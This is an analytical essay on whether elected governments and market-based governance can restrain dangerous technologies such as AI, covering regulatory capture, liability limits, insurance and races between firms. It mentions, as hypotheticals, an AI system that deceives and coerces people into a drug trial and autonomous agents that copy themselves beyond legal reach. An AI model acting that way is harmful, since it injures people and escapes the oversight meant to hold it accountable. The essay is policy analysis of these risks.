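# Can representative democracy and neoliberal governance control the risks of advanced technology?

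## The question and the terms it uses

Most rich countries elect their governments and leave most economic activity to private firms. These two arrangements largely determine how fast a powerful new technology spreads, who profits from it and who bears the risk. Nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and artificial intelligence also raise the question of whether the same institutions can hold back a technology that is dangerous enough, and do so before it causes damage.

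Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, gave a sweeping negative answer in a conference talk in San Francisco. In *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI*, Schneier (2023) argued that political and economic systems from the mid-eighteenth century are poorly suited to the twenty-first. He said their incentives are misaligned, since what benefits a small group often harms everyone else, and winning the next election can matter more than governing until then. Rich and powerful people exploit loopholes in the rules, which he calls hacking, and use their influence to keep the loopholes open. He added that government mostly responds to harm after it happens, which made sense as long as one person could do only limited damage.

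Schneier called the talk a work in progress, set feasibility aside and offered no finished replacement. He did not recommend autocracy, which he thinks lacks reliable ways of learning how its policies turn out. He also gave some evidence against his own thesis. Drivers need licences, aircraft designs must meet regulations, and drug makers work under complex rules from research to sale. Elected governments introduced all these controls after the eighteenth century. This narrows the dispute to whether governments that built such controls for cars and medicines can build them for technologies where even one large accident may be too many.

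### Democracy and neoliberalism are separate things

Representative democracy means government by officials whom voters choose, and can remove, in competitive elections. Voters elect legislators, who pass general laws and vote on the budget. Legislators delegate technical decisions, such as whether to approve a reactor design or a drug trial, to agencies that write detailed rules, issue licences and carry out inspections. Agencies do much of the work of preventing harm in advance, because those with licensing powers can refuse permission. Their staff are not elected, so voters can hold them to account only through the politicians who appoint agency heads and write agency mandates. Courts interpret the law and settle disputes, usually after someone complains of an injury, although a judge can sometimes halt an activity beforehand. Between elections, officials learn what people think from polls,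 public comments on proposed rules, lobbying and protest.

This machinery makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. For example, the Greek-French philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis (1997) wrote in *Democracy as Procedure and Democracy as Regime* that a constitution can require a government to submit a budget every year, but could never lay down what the budget should contain.

"Neoliberal" is a looser word that critics often use. One of them, the geographer David Harvey, defines neoliberalism in *A Brief History of Neoliberalism* as a theory of political and economic practice which holds that human well-being advances best by "liberating individual entrepreneurial freedoms and skills" under strong private property rights, free markets and free trade. Under this theory, the state should guarantee the currency, maintain the police and the courts, and create markets where none exist,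 for instance in water, education or pollution, but otherwise do as little as possible. According to Harvey, adherents favor this limit because they believe that officials cannot know enough to second-guess prices and that powerful interest groups will bend any intervention to their own benefit, particularly in democracies.

Harvey's definition describes a doctrine, but what happens to a technology depends on what governments do. In this report, neoliberal governance therefore means the practice of governing mainly through markets, private firms, light or delegated regulation, and international competition for investment.

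The criminologist John Braithwaite (2008) argues in *Regulatory Capitalism* that rules have multiplied under this practice. Since about 1980, he says, states have run fewer things and regulated more of them, while regulation by bodies outside the state has grown even faster. In the book's foreword, the political scientist David Levi-Faur gives figures from his study with Jacint Jordana of 16 sectors in 49 countries. Governments in the sample created fewer than five autonomous regulatory agencies a year from the 1960s to the 1980s, and more than 20 a year from the 1990s to 2002, with a peak of almost 40 in the mid-1990s. By the end of 2002, about 60% of the sector-country pairs had an agency.

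That is good evidence against the idea that governments simply withdrew. It is much weaker evidence that they restrained anything, because counting agencies doesn't show what they forbid. A government that sells its telephone company may need a telephone regulator for the first time, and may still control less than it did as the owner. Finance gives a stronger reason for caution. The political scientist John Cioffi writes in *After the fall* (2011) that before the crisis of 2007–09, American firms could choose among several regulators and settle under a lenient one.

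Braithwaite would drop the term "neoliberalism"; he treats it as one of several detours in the development of "regulatory capitalism", in which markets and regulation grow together. The definition used here keeps the term but accepts his facts. Because it includes the words "light or delegated", the existence of many rules is not enough to refute a claim about neoliberal governance. A refutation must also consider who wrote the rules and who can enforce them.

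Neoliberalism and democracy have each existed without the other. In Chile, General Pinochet overthrew an elected government in 1973 and later brought in economists trained at the University of Chicago. Harvey recounts that they privatised public assets and social security and opened fisheries and forests to unregulated private use, while the regime violently repressed left-wing organisations. In Western Europe and the United States, for roughly three decades after 1945, elected governments controlled capital flows, pursued full employment and, in Britain, France and Italy, owned industries such as coal and steel. This is usually called "embedded liberalism" because social and political constraints surrounded the market.

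The distinction matters for assigning blame. If elected governments fail to restrain a technology, the cause might be elections, reliance on markets, or neither. Democracies were not reliably cautious before neoliberal policy spread. In the post-war decades, insecticides caused the damage that Rachel Carson described in *Silent Spring* (1962). Castoriadis, in the 1993 interview *The Revolutionary Force of Ecology*, counts her book among the first to spread awareness of what industry was doing to the environment. According to Harvey, almost every state, including Sweden and New Zealand, has adopted some version of neoliberal policy since the 1970s. Evidence from present-day democracies therefore mostly reflects democracy and neoliberalism combined, and only comparisons across periods or countries can begin to separate their effects.

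### Why some risks are harder to govern than others

An externality is a cost of an activity that falls on people other than those who choose the activity and profit from it. Suppose a chemical plant brings in 10 million a year, costs 6 million to run and ruins fishing worth 9 million downstream. The owner gains 4 million and keeps the plant open, but the owner and the fishermen together lose 5 million. Public interest theorists, as Cioffi calls them, commonly cite externalities as a reason for regulation. Private interest theorists reply that the regulated industry may end up controlling the regulator, and that regulation may then do more harm than the problem it was meant to fix.

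Everyday externalities are still fairly manageable. Car crashes, for example, happen often, soon after the mistake that caused them, and to victims whom a court can identify. Insurers can price them, engineers can learn from them, and politicians who ignore them will face complaints. Harms that are rare, delayed, or suffered by people a court cannot identify are harder to control.

When disasters are rare, officials get little feedback on whether their decisions were safe. If a technology has a one in a hundred chance of causing a disaster each year, the probability of twenty years without one is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82%. An official who loosened the rules at the start would therefore probably look right twenty years later, but the good record would not prove that the risk was small. When harm is delayed, the people who approved the product may have left office or sold their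 shares by the time it appears.

When many countries share a risk, a country that holds back bears the full burden of its caution but gets only part of the safety. Schneier remarks that legislatures still govern places the size of France or Virginia, though very few problems are now that size. Irreversibility is the worst of these features because it rules out trial and error. Every method of learning from accidents depends on enough remaining afterwards to apply the lesson.

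How to respond when such a risk is also uncertain is one of the oldest disputes in the subject. Castoriadis used the example of climate change, which was much less well understood in 1993 than it is now. He said no one could be certain whether the greenhouse effect would raise the sea level, but he thought the stakes were so enormous that caution was the only defensible attitude. He accused the first President Bush and free-market politicians of using the same uncertainty to justify carrying on as before. His maxim is persuasive when the possible loss is vast and the precaution requires little sacrifice. It helps much less in most real disputes, where the precaution requires a large sacrifice or delay would lead to deaths that the technology would have prevented.

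### What it would mean for a system to limit itself

A self-limiting political and economic system restrains its own dangerous activities without being forced to by collapse or an outside power. The idea owes much to Castoriadis, who applied it to democracy. He thought that people in most societies have traced their laws to a source beyond themselves, such as gods, ancestors, history or the market. Citizens of a democracy know that they made their laws and can remake them, so nothing outside them sets their limits. In *The Greek Polis and the Creation of Democracy* (1983) he therefore called democracy "the regime of self-limitation" and also a regime of historical risk. Padilla (2020), in *A Theory of Tragedy in Cornelius Castoriadis*, connects this passage with Castoriadis's view of democracy as tragic. The Athenians were free to restrain themselves but, out of hubris, did not, and their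 city fell.

Self-limitation in this sense is a task that free people face and may fail to perform. Castoriadis extended the task to technology. He argued that scientists, as scientists, cannot set the limits or goals of their own work, so the decision has to be political. Defenders of elected parliaments can use his concept but cannot claim his support, because he called Western systems pseudodemocracies, in which officials and parties make the important decisions behind the scenes. He also thought that voters elected representatives largely to be rid of political questions.

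The economic historian Karl Polanyi, in *The Great Transformation* (1944), offers a mechanism by which restraint comes about, which Castoriadis does not. He described the nineteenth century as a "double movement". Merchants and manufacturers extended the market to everything, including labour and land, which nobody produces for sale. The people this hurt, chiefly the working and landed classes, pushed back and obtained factory laws, land laws and agricultural tariffs. Even business needed central banks to protect it from violent swings in prices. Polanyi thought that pressure had to come from outside the trading classes, who had "no organ to sense the dangers" of exhausted workers, stripped forests and polluted rivers because such things do not affect profits.

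In Polanyi's double movement, society tries to protect itself as the market expands. Gareth Dale shows in *Karl Polanyi's The Great Transformation* that Polanyi thought this protection could create new instability rather than restore balance. Tariffs and other protective measures saved people from ruin, but they also restricted trade and made slumps worse, which led to demands for more protection. Workers used the vote to seek protection from the market while owners kept control of the economy, and neither side could prevail. Polanyi argued that this deadlock led to the rise of fascism, which left parts of Europe with social protection but without democracy.

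A second difficulty is that Polanyi's countermovement drew its strength from people the market had already injured, and a disaster that has not yet happened has no victims who could organise. His mechanism can explain limits on child labour, but it gives little reason to expect limits on an engineered pathogen before its first release.

The term "self-limitation" also leaves open who does the limiting. According to an essay published by Social Europe, market thinkers such as Friedrich Hayek admired pure markets because nobody could steer them. But if nobody can steer a market, nobody inside it can act when the whole system is heading for collapse. Large corporations are better placed to act, the essay acknowledges, though they have their own interests to protect. Legislators can also act, and voters can replace them if they don't. Neoliberal governance therefore relies on the democratic institutions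 around it for much of its restraint.

### Three tests, and what each kind of evidence can show

The same three tests apply to every case that follows. Restraint in advance is a limit that takes effect before the harm it is meant to prevent occurs on a large scale. Correction after harm is a limit that governments or firms adopt because serious harm has happened. A lasting correction stays in place when good times return and despite lobbying against it.

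The post-war settlement met some of the tests but not others. On Harvey's account, its designers wanted to prevent another slump like that of the 1930s and the rivalries that had led to war. It was therefore an impressive correction after harm, not restraint in advance. It hardly counts as self-limitation either, because depression and world war had forced it on governments. It lasted about thirty years before governments began to dismantle it.

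A limit must also be binding. Castoriadis dismissed the conventions on climate change and biodiversity that governments adopted at the 1992 Rio summit because they lacked concrete measures and sanctions. Signing such a convention does not meet the test of restraint in advance, although it may prepare the way for something that does. We also can't assume that a disaster would bring correction. Castoriadis wondered whether an ecological catastrophe would wake people up or bring authoritarian regimes to power, and said that no one could answer.

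A society can handle ordinary harms tolerably well by correcting them late, provided the corrections last. When harms are irreversible, only restraint in advance is of much use. It is also the hardest form of control to recognise, because when it succeeds, the outcome looks the same as if there had been no danger. A ban on a technology that would never have hurt anyone could therefore look like a success, and the tests do not show whether a limit's benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

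No single body of evidence covers the whole question. Theoretical models show what follows from stated assumptions about voters, politicians and firms, but not how often those assumptions hold. Voting data record what people did at real elections, where many other issues were also at stake. Survey experiments isolate one issue at a time, but respondents' choices have no consequences for them.

Financial regulation has the longest record of crisis, reform and relapse, so it is the best evidence on whether corrections last. However, governments can rescue banks with public money, and they have no equivalent remedy for an irreversible accident. Case histories of other technologies can prove that restraint was possible at least once, but not how often it succeeds, because historians choose memorable cases and near-misses often leave no trace. Comparing democracies with other governments helps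 to isolate the effect of elections, although these countries also differ in wealth and administrative skill, and autocrats have more power to hide their failures. The record on AI up to late 2026 is the most direct evidence but also the shortest, and much of it concerns laws and promises too recent for anyone to know whether they will last.

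## Why elected governments may act too late

Schneier complains that governments mostly respond to harm after it happens. Economists and political scientists have offered at least four explanations for this pattern. They should be considered separately, because a government whose voters cannot see the benefits of prevention has a different problem from one whose regulators have come to favour industry.

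### Successful prevention is hard to see

Suppose a country is considering a safety rule that would cost $1 billion a year and eliminate a 5% annual chance of an accident that does $50 billion of damage. The expected saving is 5% of $50 billion, or $2.5 billion a year, which is two and a half times the rule's cost.

A president with a four-year term judges the rule differently, because even without it the probability of four years with no accident is 0.95 to the power of 4, or about 81%. In those terms, the president spends $4 billion without preventing an accident. In the other 19%, the rule does prevent one, but voters can't tell, because they see only another four years without an accident. A rival who promises to scrap the rule can offer $4 billion in tax cuts and has a four in five chance of reaching the next election before an accident happens.

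This argument assumes that voters notice the cost, that they judge governments by events rather than by risks, and that politicians care mostly about the next election. It does not assume that voters are foolish. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a formal model in which voters are fully rational but only politicians know their own motives. The voters are certain that incumbents spend less on disaster prevention than would be best for voters, but still re-elect them at very high rates. If a minister asks for a billion dollars for flood defences and no flood comes, for example, voters will struggle to tell whether the minister was worried about floods or wanted to help friends in construction.

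The model proves only that governments can underspend even when voters are rational. Evidence on real voters is mixed. Neil Malhotra argues in Good Authority that voters do not reward politicians for being prepared, while *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2026) reports robust majority support for prevention.

The best reply is that politicians don't have to win the argument again every term. A legislature can pass the rule once, when the subject is popular, and give it to an agency whose staff are not elected. The cost can also be as hard to see as the benefit. In a country of 330 million people, $1 billion a year comes to about $3 each, which few taxpayers would notice. But governments often make the industry that creates the risk pay for the safety rule. If five companies split the $1 billion, they will certainly notice paying $200 million each a year, at least until they can pass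 the cost on to customers.

### Small groups organise more easily than large ones

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why the side with less at stake in total may apply more pressure. Each of the five companies would save $200 million a year if the legislature repealed the rule. A company that spends $10 million on lobbying can expect to profit within a year if it raises the chance of repeal by more than five percentage points, even if the other four contribute nothing. The public as a whole gains more from the rule than the companies lose, but the gain is less than $8 per person. Hardly anyone will read a consultation document for $8, and people who leave the work to others get the same protection.

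George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, applied this reasoning to regulators in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). His colleague Sam Peltzman sets out the argument in *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues. Consumers have so little at stake in any one rule that it is rational for them to stay ignorant of it. Producers have enough at stake to inform themselves, and because there are few of them, they can organise lobbying, campaign money and jobs for politicians who leave office. Stigler concluded that, as a rule, regulation "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated ...". But he wrote in the same passage, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day* (2018), that regulation may also be "thrust upon" an industry.

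"Regulatory capture" has become the usual name for Stigler's idea, although his article never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. People also use it for almost any regulatory failure. Carpenter and Moss (2014) set out to make it more precise in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They define capture as regulation being consistently or repeatedly turned away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in full in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*). A critic therefore has to show that the industry brought the result about, because an industry can benefit from a rule without having captured anyone.

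Much of the traditional evidence fails this test. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would adopt the railroads' point of view as it aged. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss object that it proves only that one potentially interested observer expected capture. Another common example is the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to widen the broadcast band, which later writers blamed on stations that wanted to keep competitors out. Moss and Jonathan Decker found essentially no evidence of this, and found that every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

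Carpenter has also described how an honest regulator could appear captured. A drug regulator has more data on older companies than on new ones, so it has good reason to be less wary of the older companies' products. This gives the older companies a lasting advantage without any lobbying.

Stigler was thinking mainly of rules that keep out competitors, such as occupational licences. The makers of a dangerous technology may be more interested in weakening the rules, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the book's conclusion, they judge that industry pressure to reduce regulation is probably now considerably more common than pressure to expand it. They also distinguish weak capture, which leaves a rule less useful than it could be but still better than no rule, from strong capture, which makes it worse than no rule.

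Suppose lobbyists weaken the $1 billion safety rule so that it reduces the yearly risk by three percentage points instead of five. The rule is then worth $1.5 billion, which still exceeds its cost, so the capture is weak. If they weaken it to one point, it is worth $500 million, and the capture is strong because the country would be better off repealing or replacing the rule. Moss and Carpenter say that credible evidence of strong capture is difficult to find, and they suspect that it is quite rare. They credit existing defences such as judicial review, the press and the duty to consult the public on proposed rules.

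This is a good answer to people who would abolish regulators because industry captures them. It is less reassuring to people who worry about catastrophes, because the three-point version of the rule counts as weak capture but still leaves a 2% annual chance of a $50 billion accident. The definition is also hard to apply when lobbying succeeds before any rule exists.

Industry sometimes loses. In the essays that Lancieri and colleagues collected, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls Stigler's famous sentence false. One of his counterexamples is the 2014 rule that requires rear-view cameras in new cars, which carmakers strenuously opposed and which officials expected to cost more than $600 million a year. From 2009 to 2012 Sunstein ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, so he is defending a process he helped to run, but the carmakers' opposition is hard to reconcile with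 the idea that they acquired the rule for their benefit. Carpenter adds the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962. Established drug companies fought both laws even though they stood to benefit, but both passed after drug disasters.

### Governments depend on private investment

Politicians might hesitate even if no company lobbied them. The political scientist Charles Lindblom made this case in "The Market as Prison" (1982), which Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, summarises. The argument runs roughly as follows:

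1. Governments need jobs and growth to stay in office.
2. In a market economy, private owners decide whether to invest and hire. Governments can induce them to do so but cannot order them to.
3. If a new rule lowers expected profits, some owners will invest less or take their money abroad.
4. Voters will blame the government for the slump, so politicians who foresee this drop the rule or soften it in advance.

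Business has structural power over elected governments because policies that hurt it cause economic harm automatically, without anyone having to make a threat. Farrelly gives the example of doubling the minimum wage overnight, which no political party would do because of the unemployment and capital flight it could cause. Structural power is difficult to measure because the proposals it deters may never reach a vote. Lindblom did not think that it stopped all change. He also did not think that democracy could simply do without markets, because every democratic nation-state so far has arisen alongside one.

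In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) used a formal model to test this theory. They found that once the right taxes and transfers are in place, virtually any division of consumption between wage earners and owners is compatible with continued private investment, and concluded that the theory is false in that sense. But they also found that a policy that does not reduce investment once it is in force can reduce it while owners wait for the policy to begin.

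A simple tax shows how both results can hold. Suppose companies pay 40% tax on their profits but can deduct whatever they invest. An investment of $100 then costs the owner only $60, because the tax bill falls by $40. If the investment later brings in $110, the owner pays $44 in tax and keeps $66. That is a 10% return on $60, the same as with no tax, so the tax gives the owner no reason to invest less. Now suppose the government announces the tax this year but starts collecting it next year. An owner who invests $100 today gets no deduction and will still keep only $66, so it makes sense to wait.

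Przeworski and Wallerstein were modelling the distribution of income, but their result for policies already in force is encouraging for safety regulation. If a rule is worth $2.5 billion a year and costs industry $1 billion, the government could give the companies $1 billion in tax relief and the country would still be better off. Lindblom himself suggested in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that generous financial treatment could offset strict regulation. Such a deal is much harder when the safe course is not to build the technology at all, because the government would then have to buy out investors who hope for enormous profits.

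The waiting period is a bigger problem for restraint in advance. A major safety law may go through years of drafts, consultation and lawsuits while investors see it coming, so politicians risk losing investment before they can show any safety benefit. They can limit the loss by legislating quickly or by announcing early how they will treat existing projects. Competition between countries makes the problem worse, because owners can invest elsewhere. Even so, dependence on investment seems to make restraint harder but not impossible, and how much harder depends partly on how governments design the rule.

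### Early on, nobody knows what to change

In the problems this report has covered so far, the dangers and remedies were known and the obstacles were political. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the control dilemma, which would remain even if every politician and company had good intentions. When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies, workers and customers have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

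The argument that elected governments may act too late depends on two premises: the effects of a technology are hard to predict, and changing it becomes more expensive as its use spreads. Suppose regulators have fifty suspicions about a new technology, only one of which is right, and each problem would cost $100 million to fix at the design stage. Fixing all fifty would cost $5 billion, including $4.9 billion for problems that don't exist. Ten years later everyone knows which suspicion was right, but fixing that problem now costs $20 billion. Acting early is cheaper in this case, but it would be politically risky for a legislature to spend so much on problems that might not exist. With five hundred suspicions, the early fixes would cost $50 billion, and waiting would be cheaper unless the harm in the meantime exceeded $30 billion.

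Collingridge's answer was to stop relying on prediction. He thought that some decisions about technology would turn out to be wrong, so governments should favour technologies they can still change at a reasonable cost and watch for signs of trouble. This is sensible advice for anything that can spread gradually. But flexibility costs money up front, and its benefits are invisible unless something goes wrong, so incumbents have as weak an incentive to pay for it as for any other kind of prevention.

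Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, disputes that governments usually act too late. He argues that from the printing press to ChatGPT, people have responded to new technologies with wonder, then fear, then legislation. In his account, the resulting laws locked in early designs, suppressed experiments and protected established firms. He would rely mainly on existing general law, such as contract law, criminal law and the right to sue for injury. He also draws on Olson and Stigler, but takes their work as a reason to legislate less, since the largest technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

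Dickinson is right that acting early is different from acting well, and his history of panics over novels, comic books and video games shows that fear can be a poor guide. But advanced technology, unlike comic books, could cause a $50 billion accident. Lawsuits usually come after the injury, and a court cannot collect more than the defendant owns. A company worth $5 billion with a 5% yearly chance of causing such an accident stands to lose only $250 million a year on average. If preventing the accident costs $1 billion a year, the threat of lawsuits alone will not give the company enough reason to pay for it.

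### Whether democratic control of AI is a delusion

These arguments describe tendencies. They give reasons to expect restraint to be late, weak or expensive, and each has exceptions. In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), Scott Veitch, a legal theorist at the University of Hong Kong, makes a much stronger claim. He calls it "simply delusional" to expect today's democratic institutions to check the power of large technology companies, and even more so to expect them to check the power of the autonomous AI those companies are developing. He relies partly on the familiar points that wealth brings political influence and that corporations can move across borders more easily than regulators can. He needs further premises to conclude that democratic control is impossible.

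One argument is that democratic constitutions put property beyond the reach of voters. Veitch quotes Polanyi's remark that, despite universal suffrage, "American voters were powerless against owners". He anticipates the objection that law can change, as English law did in the 1990s when it stopped allowing husbands to rape their wives with impunity. He replies that a comparable change for AI would mean abandoning property, rights and individual legal personality. This seems far too strong. A government that refuses to license a reactor or a medicine limits what the owners may do with their property without abolishing property itself.

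Veitch also assumes that autonomous AI falls outside the categories of law. He borrows the term "a-legality" from the legal philosopher Hans Lindahl for conduct that courts cannot classify as legal or illegal. AI agents are not legal persons, and Veitch thinks applying law to them would be like reading a criminal statute to a horse. Punishment cannot deter them either, since the police cannot jail software that can copy itself elsewhere.

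The comparison with a horse suggests a reply, since legislators do not need horses to understand the law. They can require the owner to pay for damage or build a fence. Similarly, they can regulate the company that trains an AI model, the business that uses it and the owner of the computers that run it. Veitch himself treats companies that collect training data from the internet as ordinary legal persons whose conduct is either lawful or unlawful.

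His conclusion therefore requires a narrower and more demanding premise, that powerful AI agents will operate without any person or company behind them that a court can reach. He cites work by Hu and colleagues on agents that manage their own money and run on blockchains, which are decentralised networks of computers. If such agents became capable and common, regulators would have serious difficulty controlling them. But that is mainly an argument for limiting the people who could release them, while those people are still within reach. It does not show that democracies are unable to impose those limits.

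Veitch argues that authoritarian states will also fail, because they can neither frighten AI agents nor count on their loyalty. If he is right, the failure comes from the limits of any state rather than from elections, and his argument gives no reason to expect a less democratic government to do better.

### Recovering from mistakes, and relying on it

Defenders of democracy can concede that elected governments often act late but argue that they are good at correcting their mistakes. Voters can dismiss a government that has failed, journalists and opposition parties have good reason to expose failures, and a new government can reverse its predecessor's policy without admitting a mistake of its own.

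Peltzman gives a supporting example in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues. In 1970–71 he served on a government committee that was considering more competition in American freight. The existing rules kept prices high, which mainly benefited truckers and their unionised workers. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, called a meeting and explained that most members had a few truckers and a union branch in their districts and were frightened by the lobbying. The reform failed, but in 1975 Ford, by then president, made it his economic advisers' highest priority. Within five years every item on the committee's 1971 agenda was law, and the lobby had more or less collapsed.

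Concentrated interests can evidently lose a policy they had won. According to Peltzman, this lobby lost because inflation had made falling prices politically valuable and Congress was spending billions of dollars to cover a bankrupt railroad's losses. The existing policy had become visibly expensive. The risk of a future accident does not appear in the budget in this way, so similar pressure may not build up until after the accident.

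The political theorist David Runciman thinks that democracies' ability to recover from crises is part of the problem. In *The Confidence Trap* (2013), he follows the established democracies through crises from the end of the First World War to the financial crash of 2008, and argues that they are better at getting out of emergencies than at avoiding them. Each escape encourages politicians and voters to believe that the system will cope next time, so they postpone difficult decisions and drift into another crisis. This confidence is hard to dispel because democracies' record partly justifies it.

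Runciman's argument is difficult to test with his own cases. When a democracy ignores a warning, it may be complacent or right, and people at the time usually cannot tell which. The established democracies also survived all the crises he discusses, so his history cannot show how they would handle one that they had only one chance to get right. But if recovery does make democracies complacent, the safeguards that governments adopt after a crisis should weaken as memories of it fade, and banking has had enough crises for historians to check whether this happens.

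## Why markets and self-regulation may or may not contain risk

Slow governments would matter less if markets restrained dangerous firms on their own. A firm that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to be careful, even if no official tells it how. Insurers, customers, investors and competitors can also push it to be careful. But these pressures all depend on conditions that are hardest to meet when the possible harm is very large.

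### How a market can restrain a firm without detailed rules

Liability is the most general mechanism. If courts make firms pay for the injuries they cause, a profit-maximising firm will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. Shavell (2000), in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, calls such a precaution cost-justified. For example, a firm that would have to pay for a $200 million explosion will spend $1 million on an inspection that removes a 1% chance of it, because the inspection prevents $2 million in expected harm. No regulator needs to know about the inspection. But liability works this way only if victims can prove who harmed them and the firm can pay.

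An insurer that must pay for accidents also wants to prevent them. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers have enforced safety codes, audited companies, funded safety research and lobbied for stricter regulation. But they have also underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged clients to hide information. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not finance the research. The main difficulty is moral hazard, which arises because an insured firm has less to lose from an accident. Insurance therefore makes firms safer only if the insurer can tell how careful they are and charge them accordingly.

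Concern for reputation encourages firms to reduce risk when customers notice failures and can go elsewhere. Businesses hesitate to use a chatbot for important work if it invents facts, so the company that solves this problem will gain customers. Reputation works less well against rare catastrophes. A firm that cuts its yearly risk of disaster from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand can't show its customers any difference, and many of the potential victims are not customers. One firm's disaster could also ruin the whole industry's reputation, which gives each firm a reason to hope that the others will pay for prevention.

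Investors can refuse to fund reckless firms, but they need to know about the risk and have enough to lose. Suppose an investor puts $1 million into a firm that is equally likely to multiply the investment by ten or go bankrupt after a disaster. The investor can expect $5 million back on average, whether the disaster would harm a hundred people or a million, because shareholders can lose only what they put in.

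Industry standards benefit from being written by people who know the technology. But they are binding only if someone can detect and punish violations, for instance an insurer that refuses to cover firms that break them. Without enforcement, firms will follow the cheap standards and be tempted to drop the expensive ones.

### When the harm is larger than the firm

The firm's ability to pay is the condition that catastrophes most obviously violate. A court can't collect more than a firm owns, and Shavell (1986) showed formally in *The Judgment Proof Problem* how this limit weakens the firm's reason to be careful.

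Suppose a firm worth $100 billion has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the firm can lose only the $100 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year. It would therefore pay at most $100 million a year to remove the risk entirely, a hundredth of what removing it is worth. Its actual safety spending may fall short by less than this, because the first precautions are often the most effective. If each doubling of the safety budget halved the risk, for example, the firm would spend about a tenth of the right amount.

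The firm may also enter a business it should have stayed out of. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in damage.

The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes firms pay only if they failed to take proper care, than under strict liability, which makes them pay for any harm they cause. Suppose a precaution costing $80 million a year would halve the $100 billion firm's risk. Under strict liability, it would reduce the firm's expected loss by only $50 million, so the firm would not buy it. Under a negligence rule, if a court would treat the precaution as proper care, buying it would free the firm from liability and save it the full $100 million expected loss, so the firm would buy it. But the court would have to know what proper care is, and perhaps nobody knows that for a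 new technology.

### Compulsory insurance and damages for near misses

A firm in this position has little reason to buy full insurance voluntarily. A fair premium in the example would be $10 billion a year, and 99% of it would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. If the law required full insurance, the firm would go ahead only if its expected profits exceeded the full expected harm, as it should.

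Nobody could sell it such a policy. Trout estimates that no single company has as much as $20 billion of cover, and that all American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in spare capital. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) similarly puts the limit of private insurance at the low tens of billions of dollars. A $20 billion policy would raise the amount at stake in the example from $100 billion to $120 billion, or from 1% of the harm to 1.2%.

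Compulsory insurance can also increase risk. Shavell imagines a power company with $200 million in assets that must buy $1 billion of cover. If the insurer can't observe the company's staff training or plant inspections, the company may cut back on both. In his model, a firm takes no care at all if it must be fully insured and its insurer can't observe its care.

Trout still thinks insurance could make AI safer, but for a different reason. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. He thinks overconfidence and the race for market share matter at least as much as limited assets. He therefore proposes that governments require the major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. This insurer would have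 the expertise to monitor them and could fund safety research that no single developer would pay for. For catastrophes of up to about $20 billion, this seems more promising than ordinary insurance. For larger ones, it helps only if the precautions that prevent smaller catastrophes also prevent them.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes a more ambitious solution in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). Because damages can't be collected after an uninsurable catastrophe, he wants courts to award them after near misses instead. He imagines an AI system that deceives and coerces 100 people into joining a drug trial, in which each suffers $100,000 of harm. The ordinary damages are $10 million. If the jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $2 billion, so each victim would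 receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness. They are also reluctant to award a large multiple of the ordinary damages, and here the multiple is 200. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules. The 0.2% is also hard to estimate, but he replies that regulators must make a similar estimate with less information, because they make it before anything has gone wrong.

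The most serious difficulty is that near misses may be rare. In the earlier example, the firm should face an expected cost of $10 billion. If it had only a one in ten chance of a near miss, the court would have to award $100 billion after each one, which is everything the firm owns. If near misses were rarer still, the award would have to exceed the firm's assets, and the scheme would again fall short. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* also warns that companies might learn to eliminate near misses without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if catastrophes come without warning, but sees no strong reason to expect that they will.

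Shavell considered other remedies, including minimum asset requirements, liability for parent companies, prison sentences and direct safety regulation. Regulation can work even when a firm has no money to lose, provided the regulator knows what to require.

### Races between firms

Liability also doesn't cover harm that one firm causes by making another hurry. In Weil's example, Meta publishes an AI model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI takes less care to stay ahead. If OpenAI's system then hurts someone, no court could plausibly hold Meta responsible.

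A simple game shows why firms might race even though they know it is dangerous. Suppose two firms compete for $100 billion of profit. If both are careful or both race, they get $50 billion each. If only one races, it gets $90 billion and the other gets $10 billion. But each firm that races independently risks causing a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits. The table shows their expected profits in billions of dollars.

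| What the firms do | 20% risk from each firm that races | 50% risk from each firm that races |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 50 each | 50 each |
| Only A races | A gets 72, B gets 8 | A gets 45, B gets 5 |
| Both race | 32 each | 12.5 each |

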